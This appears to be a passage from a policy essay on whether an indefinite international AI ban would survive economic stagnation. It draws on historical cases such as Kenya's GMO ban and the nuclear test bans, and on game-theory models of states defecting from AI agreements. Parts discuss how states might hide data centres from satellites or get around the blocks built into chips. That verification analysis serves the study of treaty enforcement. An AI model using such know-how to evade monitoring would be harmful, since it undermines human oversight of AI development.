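Prohibition has an important weakness as a comparison for an AI ban. Millions of Americans were already breaking the law to drink, and repeal gave them legal alcohol the same week. Few voters are likely to want a superintelligence in that way. They might want the tax revenue from one, but a finance minister would notice that revenue before they did.

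### Kenya's maize

Kenya's government banned genetically modified food in November 2012, after French researchers claimed that rats fed on modified maize developed tumours. The journal retracted their paper a year later, but the ban stayed in place for nine more years. During the severe drought of 2016–17, the government kept the ban and Kenya bought white maize from Mexico. In October 2022, during the worst drought in about forty years, newly elected President William Ruto's Cabinet lifted the ban. According to Milling MEA's *Kenya strengthens GMO regulations, new rules on animal feed importation*, the decision was meant particularly to address drought and low farm yields.

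Opponents went to court almost at once, and a High Court judge suspended imports before the end of the year. *Court of Appeal Upholds Ban on GMOs Importation* (Olage, 2023) reported that appeal judges refused the Attorney General's request to lift her order in March 2023. The Environment and Land Court then dismissed one challenge for lack of scientific evidence, according to Down To Earth. In November 2024 the High Court dismissed others because the land court had already settled the question, according to Adams & Adams' *Kenya opens the gate for importation and cultivation of Genetically Modified Organisms*.

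In March 2025 Kenya's Court of Appeal again blocked GMO imports. About twenty groups, including the Kenya Peasants League and a biodiversity association, were behind the appeal (Ngotho 2025, *Civil society groups, farmers laud ruling to halt GMO importation*). A lawyer quoted in Nation's *Activists praise court ruling against GMOs, call for alternative farming methods* said the 2012 ban would remain in force until Kenya had enough evidence that the food was safe.

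The rains then failed again, and in August 2026 the American agriculture department cut its forecast of Kenya's maize harvest by 51% to 2.2 million tonnes, according to Gitonga and Kimitei's *Dry Weather Decimates Kenyan Harvest* (2026). Kenya needs about 4 million tonnes a year. In allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026), the agricultural economist Wandile Sihlobo urges Kenya to buy from South Africa, which had a record harvest of 17.4 million tonnes and is one of the few large growers of the white maize that Kenyans eat. But about 80% of South African maize is genetically modified, according to Freight News' *Lifting ban on GM maize imports prudent for Kenya*. In August the government announced that it would import a million bags, or 90,000 tonnes, for its reserves, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). That is about a twentieth of the likely shortfall.

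The planting of modified maize in Kenya is also delayed. The regulator approved a pest-resistant variety in 2025, and activists challenged the approval in the High Court at Kisumu. Capital FM's *Expert Defends Safety of Bt Maize* (2026) reports testimony that farmers lose hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year to stem borers and fall armyworm. KBC's *NBA tells court it is fully capable of regulating GMOs in Kenya* reports that the hearing had ended and both sides would file written arguments by July.

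The government dropped a costly ban in hard times, as the argument against an AI ban predicts. But that argument leaves out the judges and farmers' groups who then intervened. Independent courts can hold a government to a ban that its ministers want to end, even through another drought. This protection would help in a country like Britain or the United States but would do very little in China. Even where it helps, a legislature can usually change the law that the courts apply.

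The ban is also getting narrower. In May 2026 the regulator decided that a gene-edited banana does not count as genetically modified because it contains no foreign genetic material, according to CGIAR's *Kenya Clears Path for Field Trials of Gene-Edited Banana* (2026). Regulators elsewhere have made the same distinction, and the reason for the decision was disease in bananas rather than drought.

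### Reactors after the gas ran short

Several countries had decided to give up nuclear power before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and Europe's gas prices rose sharply. A 2003 law required Belgium to close all its reactors by 2025. In March 2022 its government, which included Green parties, decided to keep two of them running for another ten years, and parliament repealed the phase-out law in May 2025. The reasons were the price of energy and dependence on Russian gas. South Korea's new president, Yoon Suk Yeol, also dropped his predecessor's phase-out in 2022, but he had already promised to do so before the invasion.

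Germany had more reason than most countries to abandon its nuclear phase-out, since it had bought over half its imported gas from Russia. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Angela Merkel's government had announced a three-month moratorium on its older reactors, and a law soon followed requiring every reactor to close by the end of 2022. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* uses this as an example of a temporary halt that became permanent. When the Russian gas stopped, Chancellor Olaf Scholz ordered the last three reactors to run until 15 April 2023, three and a half months longer than planned. They then closed, although about six in ten Germans told pollsters this was a mistake.

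Germany kept its commitment partly because it could get through the winter in other ways, by burning more coal, importing liquefied gas and subsidising energy bills. The three reactors supplied only about 6% of its electricity, so running them would have helped but not solved the problem. The Greens, who had grown out of the anti-nuclear movement, were in the governing coalition and would have resisted a longer extension. The companies that owned the reactors had also spent a decade preparing to close them, with no new fuel on order and staff due to leave.

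That last reason could apply to an AI ban. The longer a country obeys a ban, the fewer people and machines it has ready for breaking it. A state that had closed its AI laboratories for fifty years would have to train engineers and rebuild supply chains before it could cheat, which would take time and might attract attention. But this is true only if the ban covers the skills and equipment, because a ban that let AI companies continue just below the limit would preserve both.

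Germany is also one of the few cases here that involves something like stagnation. Its economy was barely larger in 2024 than in 2019, and the country did not bring its reactors back. Five years is a short test, though, and by then the reactors would have been slow and expensive to restart.

### Bans that lasted

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1963 that bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. No country has done so since, a period that includes several deep recessions and a fall of roughly 40% in Russia's economy in the 1990s.

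The treaty placed little burden on its members because it let them test underground, which they did more than a thousand times. Hard times could even make it easier to keep. Nuclear tests are expensive and bring in no money, so a government short of cash gains nothing by resuming them. Russia stopped even its underground tests as its economy collapsed.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* lists the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests as one that later became law, but the moratorium failed first. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the next month exploded the largest bomb ever built. Its economy was growing fast at the time. The Soviet government also began a huge secret biological weapons programme soon after it signed the 1972 convention that banned them, and economic distress does not explain that either. Governments have broken arms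 agreements because of military rivalry in good economic times as well as bad.

Bans on human germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit, have also lasted. Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries in 2020 that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and found none that explicitly permitted it. Many of these laws date from the 1990s or earlier and stayed unchanged through the 2008 financial crisis. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, a court sentenced him to three years in prison and China tightened its criminal law.

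Bans on creating gene-edited children have hardly been tested. They have not slowed any country's growth or reduced any government's revenue, and most couples who want to avoid passing on a serious inherited disease can have their embryos screened instead. Governments would face a new kind of pressure if edited children became healthier and more successful than others and parents could see this in a neighbouring country.

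So the bans that lasted probably did so largely because they cost little, but costly commitments can survive too. Between 2007 and 2013 Greek income per person fell by about a quarter and unemployment rose above 27%, partly because Greece used the euro and could not devalue. In July 2015 Greek voters rejected their lenders' terms by 61% to 39%, but their government accepted similar terms about a week later, mainly because leaving the euro would have meant creating a new currency while the banks collapsed. Leaving the gold standard had been easier for Britain because it already had the pound.

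### Four differences between the cases

| Commitment | Cost of keeping it | Visible gains from leaving | Ease of leaving | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold standard | Very high in the slump | Strong, as neighbours recovered | Easy, by government decision | Small for most | Nearly all had left by the end of 1936 |
| Prohibition | High once income tax fell | Strong, as sellers abroad and criminals profited | Very hard, by constitutional amendment | None | Repealed in 1933 |
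| Kenya's crop ban | High in droughts | Some, from South African harvests | Easy for ministers, hard in court | None | Lifted in 2022, partly restored by judges |
| Nuclear phase-outs | High in 2022 | Some, from countries with reactors | Easy until the reactors close | None | Belgium reversed, Germany did not |
| Euro (Greece) | Very high | Uncertain | Very hard | Immediate bank collapse | Kept |
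| Atmospheric test ban | Low | None | Three months' notice | Condemnation, and tests by rivals | Kept since 1963 |
| Germline editing bans | Very low | None so far | Easy, by changing national law | None for states | Kept |

Governments mostly dropped the costly commitments and kept those that cost little. They could also see rivals gaining in most of the costly cases but not in the others, so it is unclear from these cases whether cost or rivals' gains mattered more. The gold standard helps a little to separate the two, because Germany and Britain gave way to runs on their currencies before they had seen many other countries recover. High costs were enough to push the first countries out, and seeing their neighbours recover then helped persuade the rest to leave.

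Under a worldwide AI ban, no country would have a booming neighbour to copy, so the first state to break the ban would be responding only to its own economic strain. Slow growth does not normally produce a sudden emergency like the one that pushed Britain off gold. But if one state openly broke the ban and succeeded, other governments would see it and could quickly follow, as Sweden and Denmark did when they left gold in the same month as Britain.

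Formal obstacles to leaving a commitment mattered less than one might expect. Americans removed Prohibition from their constitution in under ten months once they wanted to. Greece stayed in the euro because leaving would have immediately damaged its banks, and no treaty clause had the same effect. Where there was no immediate penalty, as with the gold standard and Barnett's tax havens, governments mostly did what suited them. States that want an AI ban to survive a long stagnation would therefore do better to make the penalty for leaving quick and certain than to declare the ban permanent.

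This sample is small and biased toward failures. People write about the gold standard and Prohibition because both collapsed, and they write less about commitments that governments kept through a bad decade. The number of failures in the table is therefore not good evidence that most costly commitments fail. Nearly all the strain came from slumps, droughts and price shocks that governments felt within months. Britain in the late 1920s and Germany after 2019 come closest to stagnation, and both governments kept their commitments.

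None of these commitments protected people from extinction. The test ban comes closest, since its signatories had come near to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, less than a year before. President Kennedy wanted to ban all tests. His negotiators asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to check for secret underground explosions, and the Soviet government offered no more than three. So the two sides banned only the tests they could detect from outside, and continued testing underground.

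## Whether the temptation to break an AI ban grows with time

A government that signed an AI ban would have some reason to break it from the first day, because being the only state with superintelligence would be very valuable. The argument against an indefinite ban depends on that reason growing stronger as stagnation continues, so that a government that complied in year five breaks the ban in year fifty. But the ban could also become harder to break over time, as machines wear out and people lose the skills that a violator would need.

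### What a government weighs

A government tempted to defect must weigh what it would gain, how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, whether others would notice in time, and how they would respond. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put most of this into one inequality. They propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove to foreign inspectors what the chip had been doing, or block forbidden work. In an appendix, they ask when two rival powers would keep an agreement built on such chips.

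Let life under the agreement be worth 1. V is the value of winning an AI race, p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first goes on to win. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. A government complies as long as

V × (1 − p) × q < 1

Quick detection lowers q towards 50%, because the other side starts racing sooner. The model includes no other penalty for breaking the agreement. Aarne and Petrie consider a V of 1.5 and a p of 10% reasonable, and with those values the agreement holds unless q is above 74%.

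The model does not include economic growth, but stagnation would affect V. If life under the ban lost a quarter of its value to a government while victory kept all of its value, V would rise from 1.5 to 2. If life under the ban lost 40% of its value, V would rise to 2.5.

| Value of winning (V) | Believed risk of catastrophe (p) | Defecting pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 68% |
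| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 2.5 | 10% | 44% |

In the last row, even a coin-flip chance of winning is enough to tempt a government. Fear can offset this. With V at 2.5, a government that puts the risk of catastrophe above 60% will comply however good its chances of winning are. (The general threshold is 1 − 1/V. Aarne and Petrie print it as 1/V, which agrees with their own inequality only when V is 2.)

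Their starting value for V favors the agreement. They say a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would have a V between 2 and 10, and they chose 1.5 as a compromise between such a state and one content with what it has. They also admit that states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, so counting both outcomes as 0 makes defection look less attractive than it is.

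### Fifty years on

The gain from breaking the ban probably increases under stagnation, since a government with no other source of growth should value AI more. How much it increases depends on whether voters still want growth after two generations without it.

Fear of catastrophe could fade after decades without an accident. With V at 2, a fall in the believed risk from 40% to 10% lowers the threshold for q from 83% to 56%. But fear could instead become a taboo, as it has with human germline editing. Governments could also have good reason to be less afraid, if researchers learned how to control advanced AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to end in that case. Their suggested conditions for ending it include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build the technology.

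Governments may also come to fear each other more than they fear AI. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the treaty against the risk of scrapping the treaty and building it themselves. A leader who thought the covert project was the greater risk could abandon the treaty even while believing the warnings about superintelligence.

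Detection could get worse if governments in stagnant economies cut inspectors' budgets, but there might also be less to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors could interview many of them, and after fifty years almost all would have retired or died, perhaps without successors.

Stagnation would also make sanctions harder to agree on, since they hurt the countries that impose them and those countries would have little growth to absorb the cost. It could also make advanced chips harder for a violator to get. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If demand fell and one of these firms closed its best production lines, nobody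 could replace them quickly. Scher and colleagues think that if governments decommissioned existing AI chips and the chip supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure for superintelligence. Stagnation alone probably wouldn't shut down the supply chain, though, because phones, cars and legal AI would still need good chips.

### Gan's clock

The only detailed model of how the temptation changes during a pause covers months rather than decades. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) describes two countries that agree to stop AI capability research for 36 months but continue safety research. One country starts six months ahead, and because both stop, its lead in capability stays the same. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, based the scenario on the AI Futures Project's work, including Plan A.

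But the number of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months. Because research has diminishing returns, four times the compute only doubles research capacity, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that cheated after two years would start from the same level of AI as on the first day, but with four times the research capacity.

The follower also learns from the leader's existing work. Gan calls this diffusion, and it accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy, and the follower has to do the remaining research itself. That is why it needs 12 months to catch a leader that is only six months ahead. Extra compute speeds up the follower's own research but not the copying, so catch-up time falls by about half in two years even though research capacity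 quadruples.

Catch-up time sets the response window, which is the time a state has to answer a rival's secret advance before that advance becomes decisive. The shorter the window, the harder inspectors have to look to catch cheating in time. Gan values mutual restraint at 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the open race. Restraint is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will spend more than that on monitoring.

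| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring to deter cheating | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

The cost of monitoring begins to exceed the gain at month 18.9, when catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for monitoring.

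If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can be sustained through month 31.8. The model stops there because the scheduled restart would then come before a cheater could catch up. A ban with no scheduled restart would reach its limit a few months later. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. A one-month delay in responding to a violation lowers the limit to month 14.8, and compute that doubles every three months lowers it to month 10.9.

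### What the dates depend on

Gan calls the example illustrative, and most of the inputs that determine the date are assumptions. He writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. The monitoring cost is also an assumption. The AI Futures Project proposed the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time as judgments in a worked example, and the 81% share for diffusion follows from them. Gan also assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader, however long the pause had lasted.

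Other reasonable assumptions change the result a great deal. If the follower's time to respond to the leader also shrinks as compute grows, the limit can move to month 12.4. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and cooperation is never supportable at the baseline monitoring cost. If the leader would win 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and the limit is month 10.8. Also verifying that both countries did the same safety research would make cooperation safer and therefore worth more, so the agreement would last longer, until month 25.5 in one illustration.

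The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would also fail to stop most breakouts. It has only a 32% chance of catching one in time, which is just enough that a government that cares only about expected value would expect no gain from cheating. The other 68% of breakouts would succeed. By Gan's formula, reducing that share to 10% would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country will pay for, even on the first day.

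He also assumes that a breakout is decisive once the follower passes the frozen leader. In his calibration, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader but does not finish first, because the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and reaches AI that outperforms top human experts in every field at month 39.6. Under an indefinite ban, a leader that failed to notice the cheating would have no scheduled restart to help it regain the lead.

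The model does not include growth, but if slow growth cut the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.2 and changed nothing else, the gain from cooperating would fall from 1.5 to 1.2 and cheating would become more tempting. Together these changes would roughly double the response window needed, from 6.89 months to about 13.6, which is longer than the 12 months available at the start. A 12% drop in the value governments place on the ban would therefore be enough to end it. Halving the cost of monitoring would move the limit back to about month 19. These numbers are invented, like Gan's, but they show that a modest drop in that value matters when an agreement was barely worth the cost of policing.

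### Freezing the chips

In Gan's model, a secret advance gets faster over time only because compute grows. If chip production stopped on the first day of the ban, such an advance would take as long in year ten as in year one. By his equations, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up at any date, because its research capacity would not grow during the breakout. That is well above the 6.89 months that cooperation requires, so with his other inputs unchanged the agreement could last indefinitely. If chips then wore out and nobody replaced them, the follower would need even longer to catch up.

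Governments would have to act early, though. If they let compute grow for two years and then froze it, each country would have 16 times the chips it started with, and catch-up time would stay at about 6.6 months, slightly too short. In Gan's model, a strict limit on chips therefore works better from the beginning than after a scare.

Such a limit would also reduce growth the most, so the measure that best protects a ban against secret projects would make any stagnation worse. A treaty that let data centres multiply would allow more growth at home but leave less time to respond to secret projects abroad.

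Few factories make AI chips, so governments could at least enforce a freeze. Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that tracking new chips from the factory remains workable even if a violation needs very little compute. They expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first. Satellites can usually find a site with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because it draws 10 megawatts and needs unusual cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

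These figures assume that nobody is hiding anything. Public information identifies the owners of about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But if the treaty controlled new production, inspectors would have to find hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. Those chips would age, and most might be useless within a decade or two.

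The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single open-source study, and intelligence agencies may be better at finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out how states would respond to finding one, and deterrence depends on that response too.

Even without a freeze, Gan's clock could not run at this speed for long, because compute that doubled every six months would grow by a factor of about 10^30 in fifty years. A stagnant world would also build data centres more slowly than a booming one, which would slow the clock further.

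### Cheaper training

Freezing the number of chips would not help if each chip could do more. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* puts the compute needed to train a human-level AI at only about 10^24 operations, based on researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing the human brain does. A brain that performed 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^24 in about 30 years. In 2023 that much compute cost around $1 million, and its price had halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban on hardware made chips ten times as expensive, a decade of ordinary progress would cancel the increase.

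If the price of compute kept halving every two and a half years, $1 million worth would cost about $240 after thirty years. But the brain is evidence only that human intelligence is possible with that much compute, and nobody knows how to achieve it. Companies have already trained models on several times as much, and those models don't match people at everything.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of AI, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls threefold each year. The smallest chip cluster that inspectors must monitor would then also have to shrink threefold each year. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose starts at 16 H100s, so the minimum would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.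 *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of the yearly fall in compute that range from threefold to sixtyfold.

Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to roughly two years of average progress at once. A jump like that during a ban could make the limits obsolete before inspectors knew about it.

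This is why the treaty restricts research as well as chips. Chip limits alone might not slow the research much. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations that went into two recent models. Half of them would have been possible even if no developer could use more than eight H100s. (Peter Barnett helped to draft the treaty and is not Matthew Barnett, who wrote the essay on indefinite pauses.)

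However, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes whose benefits depend on scale, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If so, the threefold yearly gain partly reflects the growth of compute in those years and would slow under a cap. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that some improvements need no extra compute, so even strict limits would not stop progress, but they would probably slow it. Under a ban that capped training and policed research, progress might therefore be much slower than threefold a year, though probably not zero.

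More efficient hardware would also make secret projects harder to see. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site with the same computing power would draw less than 10 megawatts in five or six years, and sites that small start to become hard to detect by satellite.

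All these trends assume decades of further innovation in computing, which fits badly with the claim that the world would stagnate. Jones expects growth to fade because ideas get harder to find and fewer people look for them, and that should apply to chips and algorithms too. Chips can keep improving while an economy stands still, as roughly happened in Italy after 2000, but Italy could buy its chips from countries that were growing. If the whole world ran out of new ideas, training would stop getting cheaper and enforcement would get easier.

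### Rivalry and stagnation

Gan gives strategic control four times the value of everything else a country would gain from surviving. Roussel and colleagues' game also depends on the advantage of winning, and Aarne and Petrie's V measures how much a government wants to dominate its rivals. None of the three models includes economic stagnation. They describe military and strategic pressure, which exists from the first day of a ban and would exist even if incomes were rising by 5% a year.

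The temptation to break an AI ban may grow over time. In Gan's model, it grows because countries keep buying chips, not because the ban slows economic growth. A prosperous world would buy more chips, so a ban that failed for this reason would not have undermined itself. A ten-year pause would face the same problem as an indefinite one. If Gan's baseline dates are anywhere near right, the agreement would be in trouble long before stagnation had any political effect.

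To judge how much stagnation contributed to a government's decision to break the ban, one would have to know whether it would have done so with an economy growing at 2%. This is hard to establish even afterwards, since a government that wanted growth would probably say it was worried about a rival.

The two motives should lead to different kinds of defection. A government that wants superintelligence to win a war can keep it secret until it is ready, but one that wants to raise incomes has to use its AI across the economy, where its trading partners would see it. A government driven by stagnation would therefore have more reason to withdraw formally, or to argue that the treaty allows what it is doing. Either step would give other states notice, so the short response window in Gan's model would matter less. Most governments that left the gold standard under economic strain did so publicly.

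A ban can still end quickly if states are able to leave it. Aarne and Petrie warn of "compute overhang", the large stock of chips that states could use for forbidden work as soon as an agreement based only on inspection broke down. Chips with built-in blocks on forbidden work would reduce this danger. But a state that found a way around the blocks would have a bigger advantage, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted.

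Governments could also offer concessions to a state that was thinking of leaving. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could use concessions to persuade the stronger one to join. Making them to keep a discontented member would be easy in a growing world economy, but in a stagnant one every concession would leave somebody else poorer.

### Small risks over long periods

An indefinite ban has to survive every year, so small yearly risks of collapse add up, just as small yearly risks of catastrophe do. A ban with a 1% chance of collapse each year has about an 87% chance of collapsing within 200 years.

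| Yearly chance of collapse | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 87% |
| 2% | 64% | 87% | 98% |

Suppose that military rivalry alone gave a ban a 0.5% chance of collapse each year, and that stagnation added another 0.5%. Stagnation would then cut the ban's chance of lasting 200 years from 37% to 13%, and its average life from 200 years to 100. That is serious damage, but the ban would probably have failed within two centuries even without stagnation. Any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually ends an indefinite ban, so showing that such a ban would collapse does not show that slow growth would be the cause.

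The yearly risk of an AI ban collapsing would probably not be constant. If it began at 0.1% and rose by 0.01 percentage points each year as memories faded and discontent built up, the ban would have only a 16% chance of collapsing in its first fifty years, but an 89% chance within 200. The first fifty years would then give little warning of the later danger. If the risk fell instead, because a taboo took hold or the necessary skills died out, the early decades would be the most dangerous, and a ban that survived them could last a very long time. There is too little evidence from other treaties to say which is more likely.

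### A ban that fails after fifty years

Someone who was 40 when the ban began would have lived out a normal life before it failed. The ban would have helped them a lot if superintelligence would otherwise have killed them, and harmed them if AI would have cured the disease they died of. The ban would also have an economic cost. After fifty years, incomes would be about 10% higher with growth of 0.2% a year, and 2.7 times as high with growth of 2%. The ban would be responsible for that difference only if advanced AI were the only way to keep growth at 2%.

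Whether the world would be safer after a ban failed depends mainly on what researchers did during it. In Gan's scenario, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. A mutual pause with continued safety research cuts this to 27% if it lasts 12 months, 7% if it lasts 24 and 2.3% if it lasts 36. A further year only cuts it to 1.5%. If he is right, a ban that failed after fifty years would have achieved nearly everything it could in the first three or four. But these figures assume that the first country to build the most advanced AI somehow removes the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79% risk, against 99% for a race. Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough.

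Gan also assumes that the pause ends in an orderly way. If the ban collapsed, governments that no longer trusted each other would probably race to build superintelligence. Suppose that building it now carried a 25% risk of catastrophe, that fifty years of safety research would cut this to 10%, and that a disorderly collapse would add 10 percentage points. The risk after a collapse would be 20%, so the ban would have helped even though it failed. If the treaty had also stopped safety research, the risk would be 35%, higher than with no treaty.

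The number of chips left when a ban ended would also matter. A state with large data centres could resume dangerous work within months, whereas one whose chip industry had closed might need a decade, and other states could use that time to stop it or negotiate a new treaty. The nuclear powers were able to sign the test ban in 1963, two years after the Soviet Union ended their earlier moratorium, because the tests in between had not destroyed anyone's government. An uncontrolled superintelligence might leave nobody to negotiate another treaty.
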